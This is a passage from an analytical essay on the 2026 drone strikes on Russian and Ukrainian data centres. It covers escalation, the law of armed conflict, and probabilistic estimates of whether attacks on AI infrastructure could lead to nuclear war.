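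There are two accounts of what happened to them. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026) reports that all three shut down indefinitely after soot got into the servers and caused widespread failures. It adds that cleaning could take up to half a year, and that replacing ruined chips would take years because of sanctions. The article summarises an investigation by T-invariant, a Russian-language science publication.

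On the day of the first strike, Yandex did not rule out that it had lost equipment at Sasovo (RB.ru, 2026). In its first statement about the supercomputers, on 26 October, it claimed that all three were undamaged, that it had already moved them to new sites, and that they would soon be working again (Kommersant, 2026).

Yandex knows the condition of its machines better than any outsider, but it has customers and investors to reassure. The summary of T-invariant's investigation names nobody who inspected them. Both accounts agree that the supercomputers were out of service after the strikes. Yandex, Russia's best-known AI company, lost the use of them for at least two weeks by its own account, and may need years to replace what it lost if T-invariant is right. The best evidence would be a successful return to service that outsiders could check.

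Even if the worse account is correct, the strikes would make little difference to the leading AI companies. Yandex's supercomputers use Nvidia A100 chips, a model introduced in 2020. Martin expects the strikes to set Russian AI back further but to have minimal effect on the global race. He cites an estimate from a Kremlin-aligned university that Russia is as much as three to five years behind the United States and China. Sberbank estimates the gap at up to nine months, according to Veja's *Drones ucranianos atingem maior centro de dados da Rússia*, but it sells AI models and so has a reason to prefer the smaller number. On either estimate, Russia was not about to reach superintelligence when Ukraine attacked.

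### Whether data centres had been a red line

A pro-war Russian blogger known as Art Jockey said that Russia and Ukraine had treated data centres as an informal red line until Putin chose to cross it, which freed Ukraine to do the same. If he is right, the strikes of autumn 2026 are a clear case of deliberate escalation, in which one side abandons a limit and the other quickly follows.

But Russia and Ukraine had both attacked data centres before. CEOBS cites a 2022 Microsoft report that Ukrainian government data centres were among the first targets of Russian cruise missiles. Militarnyi's *Unmanned Systems Forces Strike Invaders’ Data Center and Airbase* (2026) describes a Ukrainian strike on a data centre in Prymorsk, in Russian-occupied territory, and includes a photograph of the damage from February 2026. If there was a red line, it must have covered something narrower, perhaps large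 commercial sites far from the front. A blogger's remark after the event isn't enough to establish that there was one, and both sides may simply have had better uses for their missiles.

The two sides also had different ideas about what a response in kind would be. Russia had mainly hit telecoms sites in Ukraine, which had many of them. Ukraine hit the same type of target in Russia, but the sites were much larger and Russia depended on a few of them. Trach thinks Moscow was willing to accept this risk, while Bendett thinks the Russians did not expect the retaliation to "get that far, that fast". If Bendett is right, Russia escalated on purpose but misjudged what would follow. A government that considers only the kind of target could make the same mistake in a crisis over AI. If Blue and Red each destroyed one of the other's training sites, the state that had put most of its computing in the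 site it lost would suffer far more.

Ukraine then began to hit sites owned by other companies. On 12 October Art Jockey warned that disabling Sberbank's main services could make depositors panic and withdraw their money. Two days later Ukraine hit a Sberbank site, and the Ukrainian drone maker Fire Point wrote, "You didn't think it would end with Yandex, did you?" The site, however, did not yet serve customers.

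Each side also left some targets alone. Russia has not bombed the European servers that hold Ukraine's critical data, which could have hurt Ukraine more than another strike on Kyiv but might have brought NATO into the war. The closest known case is an attempted arson attack at a data centre in Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital, on 18 October. Some claimed that Russia had commissioned the attack, which would have let it deny responsibility, but CEOBS thinks the arsonists were more likely after equipment for the satellite network Starlink.

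Articles published in November still described Ukraine's attacks on Russian data centres as an October campaign. By the end of November, according to RMF24's *Ukraińcy trafiają tysiąc kilometrów od frontu. Kolejna ciężka noc dla Rosjan*, Ukraine was hitting a gas-fired power station, an oil pipeline station and a refinery. Ukraine may have decided to leave data centres alone, or it may have preferred targets that earn Russia money. The same article says Ukraine had stopped attacking refineries for two weeks in October, reportedly because President Trump demanded it. The pause seems to have overlapped with the later data-centre strikes. Ukraine may therefore have attacked data centres partly as a substitute for refineries, since damaging data centres does not raise US petrol prices.

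Russia continued its strikes. In late November it claimed to have hit server rooms belonging to MKM Telecom, according to Fakti.bg's *Moscow Reports Strikes on Oil Facilities and a Data Center in Ukraine*. On the night of 2 December its drones hit a data centre in the city of Dnipro, which the Defence Ministry said the Ukrainian army used to process intelligence and satellite images. Before talks planned for around 10 November, Zelensky had said he was ready to discuss a ceasefire covering energy or the Black Sea, though neither proposal was about data centres. The Kremlin's spokesman answered that negotiating would not restrict Russia's military action, Fakti.bg reported.

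### Whether anyone linked the strikes to nuclear use

The Russian government's reported reactions to the October strikes were practical. On 12 October the digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, said his ministry was discussing protection with the Defence Ministry. Two days later Putin met senior officials, the head of Sberbank and the governor of the central bank to discuss cybersecurity, though the Kremlin denied that the meeting was connected with the drones. None of the coverage cited here quotes a Russian official threatening to use nuclear weapons over a data centre.

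Medvedev's article in November came closest to a nuclear threat, but he did not say which attacks he thought had met Russia's conditions for nuclear use. His argument about massed attacks that cause ecological disasters might apply to an attack that damaged the nuclear plant at Balakovo, but probably not to one that shut down a search engine. Iran has no nuclear weapons, and its October warning was about attacks on data centres and cables. The reports on the Gulf strikes mention no American nuclear threat.

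An official in one of the three countries may still have linked the strikes to nuclear weapons. Russian politicians often refer to nuclear weapons, and an article about failed banking apps might not quote them. But a formal nuclear warning from the Kremlin over Yandex would have been major news around the world, so there probably wasn't one.

Moscow could have used the clause on "massive" launches of drones in its nuclear doctrine as a pretext for nuclear use. It claimed to have shot down 343 drones on one night in late November. Russia's restraint is therefore some evidence that a nuclear-armed state can lose major computing sites on its own territory to open attack without treating this as a reason to use nuclear weapons.

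Russia had little reason to respond that way, however. It was already bombing Ukraine every night with conventional weapons, and its leaders had no reason to think that Ukraine would use the delay to overtake them in AI. In terms of Ellsberg's critical risk, Russia gave up very little by accepting the loss of a few data centres, so it should have accepted almost no risk of nuclear war over them. The October strikes don't show what a government would do if it thought it had just lost the race to superintelligence.

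A conflict between great powers would differ in two other ways. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia did not have to worry that the drones were clearing the way for a nuclear attack. The strikes also came during a large war in which each government had already learned a lot about what the other would tolerate. If American missiles hit a Chinese data centre in peacetime, Chinese leaders would have to work out quickly whether they were at war.

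### Earlier strikes on Russian radars and bombers

Ukraine had already attacked targets much more closely connected to nuclear war. In May 2024 its drones damaged an early-warning radar near Armavir, in southern Russia, which watches for incoming ballistic missiles. A few days later a drone attacked another such radar near Orsk, well over a thousand kilometres from Ukraine. An American official told The Washington Post that the United States was concerned, because the radars were not supporting Russia's war in Ukraine and Russia might think its ability to deter a nuclear attack was under threat. A Ukrainian official said that Russia used them to monitor Ukrainian military activity. The two officials disagreed about what the radars were for, which is almost exactly the form of entanglement Acton describes.

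On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked several Russian airbases with 117 drones, launched from lorries smuggled deep into the country. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials thought it had hit about 20 and destroyed around ten of them. The targets included Tu-95 bombers, which can carry nuclear cruise missiles but had been firing conventional ones at Ukrainian cities. Putin told Trump that he would have to respond, and on 6 June Russia attacked Ukraine with more than 400 drones and about 40 missiles, all of them conventional.

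These attacks are better evidence about nuclear escalation than the strikes on Yandex. They damaged part of Russia's nuclear arsenal and a radar meant to warn of nuclear attack, yet Russia responded only with conventional weapons. Russia had reasons not to panic. It had other radars, as well as submarines and land-based missiles that the drones could not reach, and nobody could sensibly think Ukraine was blinding Russia before a nuclear strike of its own. Russia might have reacted far less calmly if American aircraft had bombed the same radar during a crisis with the United States.

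The order of events also affects how much evidence the October strikes add. By then Zelensky's government had seen Russia absorb attacks on its nuclear forces without using nuclear weapons, so it had good reason to think that attacking Yandex was safe. Because governments choose attacks they expect to survive, the strikes they carry out are likely to be less dangerous than the ones they reject. Russia's restraint in 2026 therefore can't be treated as a typical response to attacks on data centres.

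### The legal dispute

Russia and Ukraine are bound by Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which allows attacks only on military objectives. An object counts as one if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Iran and the United States have not ratified the protocol, but most lawyers consider this rule binding on every state.

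A data centre that processes satellite images for an army can meet this test even if most of its customers are civilians. The attacker must still take precautions and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Russia's claim about intelligence data is therefore the right kind of legal argument. Its Defence Ministry's joke about a "digital detox" does not help that argument, and the ministry would need evidence for each site.

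Ukraine has a similar problem because the protocol forbids reprisals against civilian objects. Zelensky's talk of responding in kind explains the October strikes politically, but Ukraine still needs to show that each site had military value. Bendett says that Russia's military AI depends on some of the same computing, chips and specialists as commercial AI, which would support the case for striking Yandex. The case for striking an unfinished bank data centre is harder to make. The United States has long argued that armies may attack economic targets that sustain a war, but most other governments and the Red Cross reject this.

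The protocol also restricts attacks on military targets near dams and nuclear power stations if the attacks might release water or radiation and cause severe civilian losses. An attacker who was sure that the data centre at Balakovo was a lawful target would still have to consider the risk to the reactors next door.

Lawyers also disagree about whether data is an "object" in law. If it isn't, an attacker could argue that the permanent loss of customers' files, as happened at AWS and Yandex, is not damage to civilian property.

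### Changes in siting and protection

Russia had begun to tighten its rules before Ukraine hit Yandex. In late August Putin signed a decree that lets the government temporarily take over critical infrastructure if its operators fail to protect it, including from drones, according to The Record's *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats*. After the October strikes the Digital Development Ministry drafted guidelines that sort data centres into three tiers by how much their loss would affect the state. The Kyiv Independent's *Russian ministry recommends underground data centers following Ukrainian drone strikes* reports that the guidelines recommend building underground, hiding sites from the air and adding defences against drones. One regional governor offered his region's disused open-pit mines as sites for data centres.

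Supporters of MAIM think a rival could mistake this kind of hardening for a bid for dominance. Drones were clearly the reason for it in this case, but that may be less obvious to an American analyst who finds a large underground computing site in Russia years from now.

Governments and companies outside Russia are also reconsidering where to build data centres. Euronews' *Data centres are the new front line* (2026) reports a UN adviser's view that the strikes should make Europe rethink where it puts its AI infrastructure. Insuring data centres in the Gulf now costs more, and Martin doubts that AWS, Microsoft, Google or Oracle can honestly promise their customers there that there won't be more strikes.

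Some Russian companies are looking for backup sites abroad, mainly in Kazakhstan and Belarus, and the Russian government is considering AI data centres there, according to UNITED24 Media. Copies abroad would make Russian services harder to disable, and Ukraine might hesitate to bomb a country that is not fighting it. A Ukrainian strike on these sites could bring another state into the war. Russia's nuclear doctrine allows a nuclear response to conventional attacks that critically threaten Belarus, but has no equivalent clause for Kazakhstan.

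## Putting a probability on the whole path

None of the attacks on data centres in 2026 led to nuclear use, but the record is too short to show how likely the next attack is to do so. Engineers face a similar problem when they estimate the risk of a reactor or aircraft accident that has never happened. They break the accident into a chain of smaller failures, some of which happen often enough for their rates to be measured.

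Martin Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* illustrates the method with Concorde, which had no fatal crash before July 2000. That month a tyre hit debris on the runway and burst, this ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire, and the aircraft crashed. The first two steps had happened before. Concorde's tyres failed ten to a hundred times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than 10% of these failures pierced a fuel tank. An analyst could have estimated the probability of the other two steps from fires on other aircraft, and the airlines might then have grounded the fleet before the crash.

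### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree is a probability tree that starts with one event, such as an attack on a data centre, and branches forward through the events that might follow. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. It joins two causes with AND if the disaster needs both, and with OR if either is enough.

If several rare paths lead to the same disaster, the analyst adds up their probabilities. Suppose the first event on a path happens λ times a year on average, and the later steps, once reached, have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃. The yearly rate of disaster is

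*R* = λ × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃

and the chance of at least one disaster in *t* years is 1 − e^(−*Rt*). At a rate of 0.1 a year, the chance is about 10% over one year and 63% over a decade. A "probability of nuclear war" therefore means nothing unless it comes with a period of time.

### Three models of nuclear war

Hellman, an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at Stanford, published what he believes was the first such analysis of nuclear deterrence in 2008. He considered only a full-scale nuclear war that grows out of a crisis over Cuba. Hellman's *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012) goes through the four steps:

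1. Something happens that could start a crisis over Cuba (6% a year). Hellman counted three such events in fifty years: the American missiles in Turkey, President Reagan's threat to blockade Cuba again, and American missile defences in Eastern Europe.
2. A crisis follows (one in three, since only the missiles in Turkey led to one).
3. Someone uses a nuclear weapon (10–50%).
4. The war becomes full-scale (10–50%).

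The product is 0.02% to 0.5% a year. Hellman regards this as a lower bound, because nuclear war could start in many other ways.

The first two steps together rest on one crisis in fifty years, which is less evidence than they seem to contain. When three events in fifty years are multiplied by one crisis in three events, the number of events cancels out. The other two steps are judgements. Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war in 1962 at between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at about 1%. Hellman discounted Bundy's figure because Kennedy's advisers had overlooked some of the Soviet nuclear weapons in and around Cuba. If he had used 1% as the lowest value for the third step, the bottom of his range would have been 0.002%, ten times lower.

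Hellman later adopted a simpler argument. In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (Hellman, 2020), he says a risk of 10% a year is almost surely too high, since the world would have had less than one chance in 500 of surviving sixty years of it. He thinks 0.1% is too low, because it implies that current policies could continue for about a thousand years before a full-scale nuclear war. That leaves about 1% a year, or roughly 0.3% to 3%. Sixty years without nuclear war is evidence against 10% but not against 0.1%, since the chance of surviving that long at 0.1% a year is 94%, so his argument against the lower figure rests on intuition.

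The second model covers a war that starts when the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for a nuclear attack and launches its own missiles. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) builds a fault tree from the American warning procedure and assumes that Russia's works in much the same way. When one type of sensor reports a possible attack, officers confer. If a second type also reports one, they hold a more serious conference, and if they are then confident that the attack is real, they brief the president, who decides whether to launch. In a crisis, they may brief the president after a single unexplained alarm.

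The model takes its false alarm rates from American records for 1977 to 1983, which list between 43 and 255 a year at the lowest level and either none or two a year at the next. It puts the yearly chance of a US-Russian crisis between 0 and 6%, with 2% the most likely value, and assumes a crisis lasts 13 to 30 days. It runs the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing a new value for every uncertain input.

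The median result was 0.9% a year, but a few very high results pulled the mean up to 2%. Nine in ten results fell between 0.02% and 7%, a 350-fold range. If leaders would never believe a false alarm in calm times, the median falls to 0.3% and the range widens to 5,000-fold, from 0.001% to 5%.

Part of this width comes from how the model treats failures that have never happened. It starts by assuming that every probability from 0 to 100% is equally likely, then adjusts for the cases in which nothing went wrong. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one false alarm that had led a leader to consider an immediate nuclear launch, which occurred in 1995 when Russian radar picked up a Norwegian scientific rocket. Because that single case ended without a launch, the model gives an average launch probability of one in three, which mostly reflects the starting assumption. Barrett and colleagues accept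 that such methods are better at producing a range than a best estimate.

The model is more useful for comparing policies. If both countries convincingly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to check an alarm, and the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. If each secretly took its forces off alert half the time, the risk would fall to about 0.5%.

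*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) sets out 14 scenarios meant to cover every way one state might attack another with nuclear weapons. In six of them, a state knowingly strikes first after a direct war, a proxy war or a crisis escalates, either intentionally or inadvertently. In the other eight, a state wrongly believes it is already under nuclear attack, because of a false alarm or because a nuclear weapon has gone off by accident, without authorization or in the hands of terrorists.

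They also list 60 historical incidents but give no probability for any scenario. They say estimating one would take "considerable guesswork", partly because historians disagree about how close the incidents came to nuclear war.

Two of these incidents involved the kinds of infrastructure that data centres depend on. In November 1961 one failed telephone switch in Colorado cut the US Strategic Air Command off from its warning radar in Greenland and the air defence headquarters, and bomber crews prepared to take off. In 1965, after a power cut across the north-eastern United States, faulty circuits made an alarm display falsely show nuclear explosions near Salt Lake City and Charlotte. An attack on a data centre's power or cables could therefore belong in the false-alarm half of the model as well as the half that covers crises and wars.

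### What experts and forecasters expect

Researchers can also ask people to estimate the probability. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The question, as worded on the Open Nuclear Network's page about the study, is about the probability "considering current geopolitical, technological, and environmental factors".

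The experts' median answer was 5%. *Composite model* (2026), a personal blog post that cites the study, gives the superforecasters' median as 1%. Spread evenly over about 21 years, these probabilities come to roughly 0.24% and 0.05% a year.

It will be very hard to tell which group was right. If no catastrophe happens by 2045, one group will have given that outcome a 99% chance and the other 95%, so it will barely help to decide between them. Questions about smaller disasters with earlier deadlines give more chances to prove forecasters wrong. In 2022, for example, the Forecasting Research Institute's questions to 169 forecasters included the chance of a nuclear weapon killing more than 1,000 people by 2024 or by 2030.

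Including or leaving out a single incident can change an estimate a lot. In *Time to Nuclear Armageddon*, Graves puts the chance of nuclear war in the next 40 years at 11%. He counts only two major incidents, the Cuban crisis and a Soviet false alarm in 1983, which gives an average of 57 years between incidents. If he had also counted the Norwegian rocket, the average would have been about 28 years.

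| Source | Event | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Hellman's 2008 model | Full-scale war from a Cuban crisis | 0.02–0.5% |
| Hellman's later estimate | Full-scale war from any cause | About 1% (0.3–3%) |
| Barrett and colleagues | US or Russian launch after a false alarm | Median 0.9% (0.02–7%) |
| Superforecasters | At least 10 million deaths | About 0.05% |
| Nuclear experts | At least 10 million deaths | About 0.24% |
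| Graves | Nuclear war | About 0.3% |

(The last three rows convert a longer forecast into an even yearly rate.)

None of these estimates is specific to wars that begin with an attack on AI infrastructure. Delaney's figures for MAIM imply a 17% chance that China sabotages American AI projects and the United States refuses to back down, but he didn't estimate the chance that this would lead to nuclear use.

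### A worked tree for AI infrastructure

The numbers below are invented to show how the calculation works.

| Step | Central value | Divided by three | Multiplied by three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A major state attacks a nuclear-armed rival's AI infrastructure (per year) | 5% | 1.7% | 15% |
| The victim retaliates with military force | 20% | 6.7% | 60% |
| General war follows | 10% | 3.3% | 30% |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon | 10% | 3.3% | 30% |
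| **Whole path (per year)** | **0.01%** | **0.00012%** | **0.81%** |

The central estimate is one chance in 10,000 a year, or about 0.2% over twenty years. If all four inputs are off by a factor of three in the same direction, the result is off by a factor of 3⁴, or 81. Few people could claim to know any of the inputs that precisely.

If each of the four inputs is probably right to within a factor of three and the errors are independent, the result is probably right to within a factor of about nine, because errors in different directions partly cancel out. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a person's view of how reckless leaders are will shift all four numbers in the same direction.

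The surveys provide a rough check on the top of the range, 0.81% a year. At that rate, attacks on AI infrastructure alone would cause nuclear use more than three times as often as the experts expect a nuclear catastrophe from any cause. Both figures could be right if most nuclear use killed fewer than 10 million people, but anyone who defends the higher one would have to explain the difference.

It's also easy to go wrong by multiplying averages. Suppose half of all attacks happen in calm times, when the last three steps have probabilities of 10%, 5% and 5%, and half happen in a crisis, when they are 30%, 15% and 15%. The averages are 20%, 10% and 10%, as in the table. Multiplying them gives a final result of 0.01% a year, but the correct result is 0.0175%, and nearly all of that risk comes from attacks during crises.

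The tree also leaves out other routes. If 5% of attacks damaged something the victim's nuclear forces rely on, and the victim soon used a nuclear weapon in 5% of those cases, this route would add 0.0125% a year and more than double the total.

Data centres could also be attacked in a war that starts for another reason. If the chance of a war over Taiwan were 1% a year, half of such wars included attacks on data centres, and 10% of those went nuclear, the yearly chance of a nuclear war that included such attacks would be 0.05%, five times the chance on the main path. But most of those wars might have gone nuclear even without the attacks. To estimate how much the attacks add to the risk, an analyst would have to compare the chance of the same war going nuclear with and without them.

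### What can be learnt from attacks without nuclear use

Suppose that each attack has the same probability *p* of leading to nuclear use, independent of the others. The chance of seeing none in *n* attacks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually reject a value of *p* if it would make the record less than 5% likely, so the highest value they would accept solves

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

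Barrett and colleagues applied the exact version of this test to their own model. With no inadvertent nuclear war in 37 years, the upper bound is 8% a year, so their estimate of 2% is consistent with the record.

Twenty comparable attacks without nuclear use would still be consistent with a probability of nuclear use as high as about 15% per attack (14% by the exact formula). In the worked tree, an attack leads to nuclear use 0.2% of the time. It would take about 1,500 attacks without nuclear use to show that the true probability is no higher than that.

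The conservative count of strikes on data centres by mid-October 2026 was 27, which would put the bound at about 11% if the strikes were independent, but they were not. If the Kremlin decided after the first strike on Yandex that such attacks did not call for a nuclear response, the next few strikes mostly tested the same decision again. Treating Ukraine's whole campaign as one case gives an upper bound of 95%, which is almost uninformative.

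The strikes were also atypical. Ukraine had good reason to think it could hit Yandex safely, and it was already at war with Russia, so two of the tree's steps, military retaliation and general war, had in effect already happened.

The world's record of avoiding nuclear war is also a biased guide to the risk. Baum and colleagues point out that a large enough nuclear war would have left few people or none to study the record, so those who do study it will see a history without such a war, however likely one was. This bias matters less for a limited use of nuclear weapons, which would leave plenty of people to record it.

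Near misses can add evidence to a run of zeros. Hellman compares each year of nuclear deterrence to a coin toss in which heads means nuclear war. Every toss so far has come up tails, but in 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the coin teetered on its edge first. For strikes on data centres, a near miss would be a nuclear force going on alert afterwards or a leader asking for nuclear options. The reports on the 2026 strikes describe neither, which is mildly reassuring about strikes of that kind. But a government would probably keep such a request secret. The nuclear torpedo aboard the submarine B-59 stayed out of the public account of the Cuban crisis for decades.

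### Whether the numbers help

Hellman argues that even a very rough estimate can show whether the risk of nuclear war is tolerable. If nuclear deterrence failed once in 100 million years, the risk would be tolerable, but at 1% a year, a child born today would more likely than not live to see a nuclear war. An estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred and still show which of these rates is closer to the real one.

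Another argument is that governments already act on beliefs about these probabilities, whether or not they write them down. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) gives this as a reason to study forecasts. An official who opposes a strike because it "could lead to nuclear war" has some probability in mind, and a colleague can challenge that estimate more easily if the official states it as a number for a particular step.

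Sceptics argue that the numbers are mostly intuition. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, notes that assessments of the likelihood of nuclear war range from zero to certainty. Multiplying four guesses together produces another guess, although it can look like evidence. A figure like 0.01% is also easy to quote without the assumptions behind it.

There are ways to limit this problem. Barrett and colleagues mostly report a single significant digit and advise readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to particular values. The volume edited by Scouras recommends formal methods for questioning experts, which are meant to reduce bias and record the experts' uncertainty. These practices can make it clearer how uncertain an estimate is, but they can't supply the missing cases.

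Supporters also say that a tree shows which link matters most. A single chain can't show this, because halving any one of its probabilities halves the result. Ranking the links requires either knowing how hard each would be to change or using a tree with several branches. In the invented example, the main path contributes 0.01% a year and damage to shared nuclear systems contributes 0.0125%. A hotline that halved the chance of general war would cut the total by only 22%, while keeping nuclear systems away from commercial data centres would cut it by 56%. Different guesses could reverse this ranking, but the tree shows which guesses the two sides would have to argue about.

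Scouras raises a harder problem, that analysts often don't know whether a proposed measure would raise or lower the risk. Suppose a government moves its data centres underground. Rivals might attack half as often, but they might also need much heavier weapons, which could make the government three times as likely to retaliate. With the worked tree's numbers, the move would raise the yearly risk on the main path from 0.01% to 0.015%. If retaliation became only one and a half times as likely, the risk would fall to 0.0075%. The decision then depends on how a rival's generals would choose their weapons, and nobody has data on that.
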